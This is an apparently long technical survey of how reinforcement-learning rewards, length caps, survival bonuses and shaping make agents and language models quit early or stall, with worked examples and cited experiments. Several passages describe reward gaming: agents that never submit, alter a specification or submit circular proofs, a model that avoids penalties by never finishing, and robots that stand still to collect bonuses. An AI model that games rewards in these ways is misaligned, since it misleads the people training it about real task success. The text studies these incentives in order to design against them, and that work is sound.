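A training algorithm can bias the length of answers even without a reward for length. One cause is the cap on how much a single update may raise a token's probability. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 20% cap, which lets a token at 1% probability rise to only 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise freely. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that only about 1% of tokens hit the cap, but these included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which a model starts another line of reasoning. The cap therefore makes the model slower to learn when to continue. Both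 teams raised the cap.

The lengths of right and wrong answers also matter. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, treat every token except the last as a decision to continue and the end-of-sequence token as a decision to stop. GRPO gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage. Adding up the advantages of the tokens that continue and subtracting those of the tokens that stop gives the pressure on length:

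Φ = Nσ(L_right − L_wrong).

N is the number of answers in the group, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and the two values of L are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. If Φ is positive, training makes answers longer. Φ is positive only when right answers are longer on average than wrong ones in the same group. The formula assumes rewards of 0 and 1 and equal weight for every token, as in DAPO.

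A hard limit can reverse the pressure on answer length. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer of 2,000 tokens and three right ones of 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The right answers average 3,500 tokens, so Φ is about +2,600 and training favours longer answers. A hard limit of 4,000 tokens cuts the longest answer off at that length and makes it wrong. Right answers now average 2,250 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, so Φ is about −1,500 and training favours shorter answers.

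Overlong filtering would leave the unfinished answer out of the loss. If the system still counted it as wrong in the group's average, the other three answers would give a pressure of about +2,500. The choice between punishing and filtering can therefore determine whether training on the same four answers makes a model write less or more. Pressure on length may also help explain why hard limits shorten answers that already fit, since it acts on the model's general tendency to stop.

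Wrong answers are often longer than right ones even without a limit. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model in the DLER study took an average of 245 reasoning steps when it was right and 736 when it was wrong. But these averages combine easy and hard problems, and the formula depends on the difference between answers to the same problem.

Han and colleagues conclude that their method has to punish overlong answers. In it, a teacher model finds the first mistake in a wrong answer, and training discourages only the tokens from that point on. An unfinished answer may contain no mistake, so without a special rule the model could avoid punishment by never finishing. They therefore treat an entire overlong answer as mistaken. Overlong filtering has the same loophole, but there DAPO's ramp gives the model a separate reason to finish.

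The original GRPO adds its own length bias because it divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the push against each token is 0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens but only 0.0001 if it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among right answers, the tokens of a shorter one get a larger boost, so training favours brevity.

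Yu and colleagues observed the second effect. Their model's longest answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely discouraged, and answers grew longer in an unhealthy way. Giving every token equal weight made the growth healthier but added only 1 point of accuracy.

At a larger scale, the choice of how to weight tokens seems to matter less. Khatri and colleagues first found the highest performance ceiling when they weighted tokens equally among the answers to each problem, but switching their complete recipe back to GRPO's per-answer average left the ceiling about the same. They also found similar performance with and without division by the standard deviation, which the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO leaves out.

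### Agents near the end of their context window

These experiments trained models to write single answers, mostly to maths problems. An agent that works over many turns faces a similar limit in its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. If training counts a run as failed whenever the agent fills the window, the agent should learn to finish before then, and even earlier if it can't tell how much room is left.

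An agent that hurries to finish as its context window fills up may be doing so for reasons other than a length limit in training. It may be following instructions about its budget, or it may work less well with a nearly full window. In the second case, it has little to gain by continuing, so stopping then isn't premature.

An experimenter could separate these causes with the retraining test by training copies of one agent under different limits, then giving them all the same window. If the copies trained under tighter limits stopped sooner, the training limit would be the cause.

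## Can a reward for every step keep an agent from quitting?

If an agent quits because it loses points at every step, one remedy is to give it points for every step. Engineers who train simulated walkers often use a *survival bonus*, a constant reward for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen. The bonus can stop an agent from quitting, but if it exceeds the step penalty, the agent earns more by delaying than by finishing.

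### Ten steps to the goal

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step. The goal is 10 steps away and gives 5 points. An exit that counts as failure is 1 step away and gives nothing. A time limit ends the episode after 100 steps. Walking to the goal earns 5 − 10 = −5 points and leaving earns −1, so the robot leaves. The table shows the returns when the designer adds a constant to the reward for every step.

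| Added per step | Leave at once | Walk to the goal | Wander until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −50 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 100 |

With 1 point added per step, the robot goes to the goal, because that earns 5 points rather than 0. But it no longer loses points for each step, so it has no reason to hurry. With 2 points added, each step earns a net point, so wandering earns 100 points and walking to the goal earns 15. A robot that can track the time does best by wandering for 90 steps and reaching the goal on the hundredth, for a total of 105 points.

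The robot goes straight to the goal only if the constant is between about 0.44 and 1. For a goal 50 steps away, the range shrinks to between about 0.90 and 1. A designer who doesn't know how long the task takes therefore has little room for error. A bonus per tool call can cause the same problem in a software agent.

### Why the same constant is harmless in an endless task

If a task never ends, adding a constant b to every reward raises the return of every policy by

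b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ).

In a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a constant reward of 1 for every step adds 10 points to the return of every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. It also doesn't change if all episodes have the same fixed length.

If the agent can end the episode, adding a constant b to the reward at every step rewards the agent for the episode's length. Over T steps, the constant adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, where γ is the discount factor, or bT without discounting. At γ = 0.9, a constant of 1 adds 1 point to a one-step episode and about 6.5 to a ten-step one.

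This effect would disappear if the agent kept receiving the constant after the episode ended. In the example, a robot that left after one step would also collect the constant for the 99 steps it didn't use. Every run would then receive it 100 times, and leaving would again score 4 points more than reaching the goal. The sign of the rewards matters because the usual convention gives everything after the end of an episode a value of zero.

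Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIμ, an idealized agent that knows the exact probabilities in its environment and maximizes its expected return. They define death as the end of all observations and actions, and show that the agent values it the same as a permanent state with zero reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available. If no reward is negative, it avoids such actions as long as another action has a value above zero. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

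The proof doesn't cover agents that have to learn how dangerous their environment is. AIXI, a related ideal agent, learns only from episodes it survives to observe. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path falls towards zero, even if the true risk doesn't. No computer can run either agent exactly, so the result explains the incentive but doesn't predict what a trained network will do.

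### Falling early and standing still

Most experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2021 and used simulated bodies or small grids. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The cost at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the motor's torque. The policy sets the torque to θ times the angle, so θ alone determines what the agent does. This let them plot the average cost of policies across a range of θ instead of training one.

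The best policy, at a θ of about −0.1, pushes the pendulum gently back towards upright. The cost has a second low point near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Ending the episode once the pendulum tilts more than 2 radians, about 115 degrees, removes this second low point because the pendulum can never hang down. But it creates another at θ = 0.5, where the motor drives the pendulum past the limit to end the episode and stop the costs.

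Balancing is still the better policy in this case, unlike in the ten-step example, where leaving was the best choice under the robot's reward. But a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck ending the episode early if it starts from a bad point. A survival bonus or a penalty for termination largely removes this problem. Hämäläinen and colleagues didn't show an agent getting stuck this way, and early termination made little difference when they searched for good sequences of torques for the same pendulum.

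*Learning to Locomote* trained Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, then scored all the policies without the bonus. The rest of the reward gave points for moving forward and subtracted points for effort, collisions and joints near their limits. With no bonus, the robot learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. It scored far higher with the default bonus of 1 than with either of the others.

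A large bonus can make standing still more rewarding than walking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot earns the bonus at every step while standing, and the bonus plus 2 points at every step while walking. With a bonus of 1 and the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking and then falling earns more than standing indefinitely if the robot stays up for more than about 40 steps. With a bonus of 5, it has to stay up for more than about 125 steps. A beginner that falls after 80 steps would therefore earn more by walking in the first case and by standing still in the second.

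It is harder to tell why the robot fell without a bonus. It may have fallen because falling ended the penalties, but falling forward also earns points for forward movement. The researchers attribute the failure to the difficulty of discovering a basic walking gait.

The risk that an agent will learn to stand still also depends on how it controls its body. When the policy chose target joint angles instead of torques, the robot could stay standing and keep collecting the bonus by holding one constant set of angles. The problem was worst in Walker2D. The researchers avoided it by first training the robot from a wider range of starting poses, then returning to the usual one.

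Gymnasium, a library of training environments (Towers et al.), still gives Hopper and Walker2d a default survival bonus of 1 point for each step on which they haven't fallen.

### When the reward comes from demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns from examples of an expert doing the task. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward when D is higher. The designer chooses the formula that turns D into a reward, and that choice can add a hidden constant to the reward.

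| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank actions in the same order. The positive one rewards the agent for every step, which encourages it to prolong the episode (survival bias). The negative one penalizes every step, which encourages the agent to end the episode (termination bias).

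Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when an agent earns more by looping than by finishing. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for any other. At the last step before the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and an expert one is worth γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Looping is therefore at least as good as finishing if γ is 0.618 or more, and at a typical γ of 0.99 it is worth almost 50 times as much. Under the neutral reward function, a wrong action earns −R, so the same loop has a negative value and finishing is better.

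They then trained agents on five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The other three can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

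The experiments also included versions in which D stayed fixed at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an earlier remedy, learns a reward for the time after an episode ends instead of setting it to zero. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded, with 20 test runs for each of three training runs.

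| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The two constant rewards give the clearest evidence in trained agents that the sign of a per-step reward can determine the outcome. Agents given only a constant penalty solved Empty in every test run, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. With a constant bonus, agents never succeeded in any task. With the positive formula, episodes in all five tasks ran to the time limit, even though the discriminator was trained.

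The constant penalty worked less well where an episode could end in failure. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, which would be the correct, red one a quarter of the time. The paper's text accordingly reports a 25% success rate, but its table reports 38%. DAC also did poorly there, probably because it learned to value the state after an episode ends, regardless of how it ended.

The neutral formula's lead over the negative one is less certain. On GoToDoor, the lead is about two runs in 60 and comes from only three training runs per method. However, the negative formula produced both shorter episodes and a lower success rate on that task, as expected from termination bias.

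In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) found that the neutral formula failed on several standard movement tasks. The table gives each agent's return, scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's level. The last column shows the results for a reward of eᴰ, which is always at least 1.

| Task | Can end early? | Positive | Negative | Neutral | D itself | eᴰ |
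|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.11 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

All five formulas work about equally well when episodes have a fixed length, as the mathematics of constant offsets suggests. Their results differ only when the agent can end the episode early. In those tasks, an early ending is a failure such as a fall, so the positive formula's bias towards long episodes helps.

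The neutral formula may fail because a beginner is easy to tell from an expert. D is then below 0.5 on most steps, so most rewards are negative, and the agent can stop losing reward by falling, which ends the episode. The argument that neutral rewards are unbiased depends on the agent already knowing which actions the expert would take, which a beginner doesn't know.

The results for eᴰ suggest that a large positive offset also does harm. At every step, eᴰ gives at least 1 point more than D, even for behaviour nothing like the expert's. Wang suspects that this reward for bad behaviour disrupts early training. The robots may have learned to stand still, as Walker2D did with its bonus of 5, but the returns alone are not enough to confirm this.

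### A three-state test

An algorithm biased towards long or short episodes can look better than it is if the task favours the same length. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that expose this bias. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for 10 steps, or leave from one of them to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the second, EarlyTerm−, so the agent should stay as long as possible in the first and leave as soon as possible in the second.

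They tested three published implementations of GAIL, using demonstrations from an expert that behaved correctly in each task. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random choices in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three implement the same algorithm, so researchers could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which one they downloaded.

The tests also exposed a problem in an implementation that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. It compared segments of equal length, which all had the same score in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept its initial random reward function, and its performance varied from expert to random between training runs. Freire and colleagues could see this variation because they ran each method 15 times.

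### Penalties on bad endings

A designer can penalize the ending that counts as failure instead of rewarding every step. In the ten-step example, a 6-point penalty lowers the return for leaving from −1 to −7, so the robot goes to the goal for a return of −5. The robot still loses a point at each step, so it has no reason to delay.

The penalty for leaving shouldn't be too large, because leaving is sometimes right. If something blocks the path to the goal, a robot with a 6-point penalty leaves and earns −7 rather than wandering until the time limit and earning −100. With a 150-point penalty, it wanders, because leaving would earn −151. Applying the same penalty to running out of time makes leaving the better choice again, but it also gives the robot less reason to use the time limit safely when it is close to the goal and may need a few more steps.

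Designers can also choose rewards that are never negative. In *DeepMimic* (Peng et al., 2018), simulated characters learned flips, kicks and walks by copying recorded motions. At each step, a character earned up to 1 point for matching the recording's pose, speed, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass. Each part of the score was an exponential such as e^(−2d), where d measures the squared difference from the recorded pose. If the torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended and the character earned nothing more.

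Falling could therefore never increase a character's total reward. Unlike a flat survival bonus, the reward gradually shrinks if a character stands still, because the character stops matching the recorded motion. Peng and colleagues add that ending the episode after a fall improves the training data, which would otherwise consist largely of characters struggling on the ground.

Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend a similar combination of early termination and exponential rewards as a default, because it doesn't require tuning a bonus or penalty. The drawback is that large errors all earn almost the same reward. A cost of 1 becomes a reward of 0.37 and a cost of 2 becomes 0.14, but costs of 10 and 20 both become nearly zero. In their pendulum tests, the exponential version also took longer to optimize.

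### What clipping at zero hides

A simpler fix keeps the penalties but replaces any negative total reward for a step with zero. The open-source package legged_gym, which researchers use to train walking robots, offers this as a setting meant to avoid early termination problems. It applies this limit before adding any penalty for falling, so that penalty still counts.

Clipping negative totals to zero discards information about how bad a step was. If one step has a total of −0.5 and another −3, the agent receives 0 for both and has no reason to prefer the gentler movement. If every step has a negative total, walking earns the same as falling, so clipping removes the incentive to fall but doesn't add one to stay up.

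Clipping negative rewards to zero can also favour jerky movement. Suppose a steady gait earns 1 point per step, while a lurching one alternates between +4 and −4. Over two steps, the steady gait earns 2 points and the lurching one earns 0, but clipping raises the lurching gait's total to 4. An engineer who looks only at the clipped total would see an improvement, so engineers need to log the separate reward terms before clipping.

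### Agents that never submit

Language models trained with GRPO usually receive one reward for a whole answer. Adding a constant to that reward has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, but adding a constant per token teaches the model to write more. For example, if two correct answers worth 1 point each have 500 and 1,500 tokens, a bonus of 0.0001 points per token raises their rewards to 1.05 and 1.15, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1 and +1.

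Penalties on bad endings avoid this, and designers of language-model agents have started to use them. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write programs along with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. The agent can submit more than once within 20 turns, and the episode keeps its best score.

| Outcome | Score |
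|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or lower |

The agent also loses 0.25 points each time it resubmits an unchanged program or takes a turn without a valid action. Ma and colleagues included the −1.5 because an agent whose submissions nearly always earn about 0 might learn to stop submitting.

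Suppose, for example, that in a group of four attempts, one submits an honest partial proof and earns 0.1, one submits an invalid proof and earns −2.5, and two submit nothing. If submitting nothing earned 0, those two attempts would get an advantage of about +0.55, nearly as much as the honest attempt's +0.64. With a penalty of −1.5 for submitting nothing, they get −0.16 and the honest attempt gets +1.56. But if all four submit nothing, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

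The penalty also makes an altered specification score better than no submission. The agent still has no reason to alter it, because any honest attempt, even a program that doesn't compile, scores at least 0.

Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on one benchmark of proof-and-program tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Ma and colleagues describe an agent never submitting as a risk they designed against.

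Jayadas and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The small search agents they trained answered more often when any well-formed answer earned a minimum reward. Such a minimum works much like a penalty for not answering.

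## Which shaping rewards leave the decision to stop unchanged?

A bonus for every step and a penalty for a bad ending both change the value of stopping, so a designer has to tune them to each task. One kind of shaping reward avoids this. The designer assigns every state a number, its *potential*, and the agent's shaping reward at each step is the change in potential, which is negative when the potential falls. If the agent gives back whatever potential remains when the episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does.

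### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the central result in 1999. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential and γ the discount factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the theorem for tasks that never end and have a discount factor below 1. Adding F to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, no other form of added reward for transitions between states comes with that guarantee, apart from rescaling the reward as a whole.

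The proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next one subtracts it. The potentials of all the states in between cancel in this way, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the episode has already started there. In an endless task, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking.

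Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 10, 20 and 30, then stops. The potential after stopping is zero.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 7 | 5.67 |
| 4 (stop) | 30 | 0 | −30 | −21.87 |

The last column adds up to zero. The agent receives positive shaping rewards for the first three steps, then a negative one when it stops, which cancels them after discounting.

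### What the agent keeps when it stops

The total comes to zero only because the potential after stopping is zero. If an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and its size depends on where and when the agent stopped. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows with a small example that this can reverse the agent's choice. From a state with a potential of 0, an agent can move to either of two endings. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 and 109.

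Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the final step, but that isn't enough, because the agent would still keep the shaping reward from earlier steps. In the four-step example, leaving out the −30 would let the agent keep 21.87 points for reaching a high potential and stopping there.

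Giving every ending the same potential also works, but only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 30 at every ending, the leftover term adds 27 points if the agent stops after one step and 10.5 if it stops after ten, which gives it an incentive to stop early. A negative potential would give it an incentive to delay stopping.

Setting the potential to zero when the episode ends also fixes the problem with a constant bonus per step. At a γ of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every other state gives the agent 1 point for each ordinary step. When the episode ends, the potential rises from −10 to zero and the agent receives 10 points, which is the discounted value of 1 point per step forever. The agent therefore loses nothing by finishing, whereas a plain survival bonus would make it delay finishing.

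Grześ also applies his rule to time limits, because the agent's actions determine where it is when time runs out. This suits algorithms that count no reward after the cutoff. If an algorithm treats the cutoff as a truncation, the last state should keep its usual potential. The algorithm's estimate of future reward already subtracts that potential, so the shaping reward for the last step has to add it.

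### The milestone agent with a potential

The agent at the milestone can stop, or give up 10 points for one attempt at a prize of 40, which succeeds with probability p. Suppose the designer replaces the milestone bonus with a potential-based reward, without discounting. The potential is 0 before the milestone and 30 once the agent reaches it, so the agent still receives 30 points on arrival. Whether it then stops or tries for the prize depends on the potential assigned to each state where the episode can end.

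| Potential after stopping | After success | After failure | Further return from stopping | Further return from trying | Try if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 40p − 40 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70p − 40 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40p − 40 | Never |

If the potential is zero at every ending, the agent loses the 30 points whether it stops or tries, so it makes the same decision as an agent with no bonus. If it keeps the 30 points when it stops but loses them when it fails, the potential acts as an at-risk bonus and the required chance of success rises to 4/7. The last row could result from a simple programming error, in which the code sets the potential to zero when the environment ends the episode but not when the agent does. Stopping is then at least as good as trying, even when success is certain.

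A correct potential can't make work worthwhile if the task's own reward doesn't. If the designer of the 20-unit job turns its 30-point milestone bonus into a potential and sets it to zero at the end, an agent that stops after ten units earns −10 + 30 − 30 = −10 points, so the best policy is to do nothing. If the task also gives the agent the 2 points at which the designer values each unit, the best policy is to finish all 20 units, with or without the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the original reward.

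Potential-based shaping therefore addresses only one cause of premature termination. It lets a designer guide the agent without adding a new incentive to stop. If the agent stops because the original reward is too small or the step penalty too large, shaping leaves that incentive in place.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem describes the best policies, but training may end long before the agent finds one. Zeroing the potential at the end of each episode can make the search harder. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in a task that gives 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, as they would without shaping. An agent that gets within one step of the goal therefore does no better than one that never moves.

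Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at every ending has no effect on a language model trained with basic GRPO and no discounting. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every total reward. GRPO cancels such constants, so the updates are the same as without shaping.

An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still use the shaping. The shaped return from any state s is the original return from s minus Φ(s). If the potential is a good forecast of the original return, this difference shows whether the return was better or worse than expected. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of values, shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the table's initial values. The equivalence holds for common ways of choosing actions, but Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks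 without qualification.

Initial values therefore strongly affect how quickly an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko tested an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They used the best possible potential, the true value of each square, so that a correct move had a shaped reward of zero and any other move had a negative one. When every entry in the agent's table started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. It learned quickly when the entries started at zero. Entries that start at −1 make slightly bad moves look like improvements, so the agent repeats the first ones it tries. Entries that start at 1 make every move look worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all many times.

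Müller and Kudenko's experiments with Cart Pole show how a potential that should be harmless can make an agent end its episodes early. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. Müller and Kudenko raised or lowered the potential of every non-terminal state by the same amount. With their discount factor of 0.99, lowering them by 100 adds 1 point to every ordinary step and 100 points to the step that ends the episode. In theory this doesn't favor ending the episode, because 1 extra point per step forever is also worth 100 at this discount. But agents trained with lowered potentials consistently scored close to zero.

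The likely reason is that a beginner gets the large reward as soon as it fails, but needs many updates to learn that staying up is worth more. With the potentials unshifted or raised, agents reliably learned faster than without shaping. But in Mountain Car, lowering the potentials by 100 gave the best results. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of a hill, and the shift cancels this penalty. The episode also can't end before the time limit unless the car succeeds.

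A time limit can cause a similar problem. In a grid task with a penalty of 1 point per step, the recommended shift made any ending attractive to the agent, including the cutoff after 250 steps. Some of the five runs got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The others converged very quickly. Longer episodes might have helped, because the agent would have been more likely to find the goal before the cutoff.

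### Letting failed episodes keep their bonuses

Some designers give up part of the guarantee to keep the training signal. In *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an agent in a grid world follows instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". It earns a bonus λ for each simpler task it completes that seems relevant, such as going to the red ball, but only once per task in each episode.

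If the episode succeeds, the system subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, adjusted for discounting, so the return is the same as it would be without shaping. The agent keeps the bonuses if the episode fails. Mirchandani and colleagues argue that subtracting them after failures too would preserve the optimal policy but leave every failure with a return of zero, which could remove the benefit of shaping.

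To prevent the agent from preferring a failure with many bonuses, they keep λ small. The condition is

λ < γᴴr / K,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r is the reward for succeeding at the last of them and K is the number of simpler tasks. In one of their environments, H is 128, K is 36 and a success at the last step earns 2 points. Without discounting, each bonus would have to be below 2/36, or about 0.056 points. A designer who knows that good policies finish sooner can allow more.

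The condition assumes that the best policy always succeeds. When success is uncertain, ELLA's rule shifts the decision towards stopping, and larger bonuses shift it further. Suppose the agent at the milestone has collected bonuses worth b and keeps them unless it wins the prize. Stopping leaves it with b, while trying leaves it with an average of 40p − 10 + b(1 − p). It should therefore try only if p exceeds 10/(40 − b). For a b of 1, this threshold is 0.256, barely above the original 0.25, so the bonus changes only close decisions. For a b of 10, the threshold is 0.33, and for a b of 30, trying is never better than stopping.

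Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with an unshaped agent and an earlier language-based method in six environments, with three training runs each. ELLA learned faster in most of them. It brought no gain in an environment where the simpler tasks were nearly as hard as the full task, and only a marginal gain in another with more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The comparison doesn't include a version that also subtracts the bonuses after failures, so it can't show how much keeping them after failures contributed.

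Cipollone and colleagues avoid the compromise by training two learners on the same experience. The first chooses the actions and learns from a shaped reward whose potential isn't set to zero at the end of an episode, so it still favors promising states even when episodes fail. The second learns only from the original reward, and the designer deploys that one. They prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and every action keeps some chance of being tried. Overvaluing the stop action in the first learner therefore lengthens training but doesn't distort the deployed learner's final decision about when to stop.

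### Fading, repaying and correcting a bonus

Another approach is to gradually reduce the bonus to zero during training. Once the bonus is gone, the agent learns from the task's reward alone, so the bonus can't affect the best stopping point. But if the agent has already learned to stop at a threshold every time, removing the bonus won't by itself give it experience of continuing past that point.

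In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested fading in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for exploring. The bonus was larger for unfamiliar situations and faded to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, but fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. The agents apparently still needed the bonus late in training, so the result may not apply to tasks where shaping is useful only at the start.

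They also tested methods that subtract exploration bonuses later in the same episode. Subtracting all the bonuses at the last step preserves the optimal policies, but discounting makes the final penalty very large in long episodes. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, offsetting 1 point from the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 points a thousand steps later. Agents trained this way never scored. Subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first, keeps the penalties small. A one-step delay worked best in their trials, but those agents still scored worse than agents with the uncorrected bonus.

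Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) changes a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. It relies on estimates of the task reward and the bonus that will follow each action. Suppose continuing earns 10 points of task reward and 3 of bonus, while stopping earns 6 points of task reward and 9 of bonus. The agent would stop, because 15 points is more than 13. ADOPS lowers the bonus for stopping to just under 7, so that continuing has the higher total. If the agent wrongly estimated the task reward for stopping at 11, ADOPS would leave the bonus alone and the agent would stop. The proof that ADOPS preserves optimal policies assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the training algorithm settles only on stable policies.

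In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS scored higher than fading and the delayed subtractions, with 20 runs for each version of ADOPS. The version that phased in the correction as the estimates improved scored highest, and it was the one Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). They measured game scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether any method affected when agents chose to end an episode.

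Potentials can also change during training, such as when a neural network learns them. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it entered. If the potential is 30 when the agent enters and an update raises it to 40 before the agent leaves, the agent should lose 30. Bahrpeyma notes that this can fail when an algorithm stores old steps and later recalculates only one of a step's two potentials. Recalculating both with the current network is consistent, but the reward then keeps changing while the agent learns. A learned potential also won't be zero at the end of an episode unless the designer sets it to zero.

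In a 2025 extension that Bahrpeyma also reviews, Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so bonuses for new information can be written as a potential. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the guarantee is weaker than the original. If the potential is bounded and only rises over training, the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal, but it isn't guaranteed to become exactly optimal.

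### Making stopping worth exactly zero

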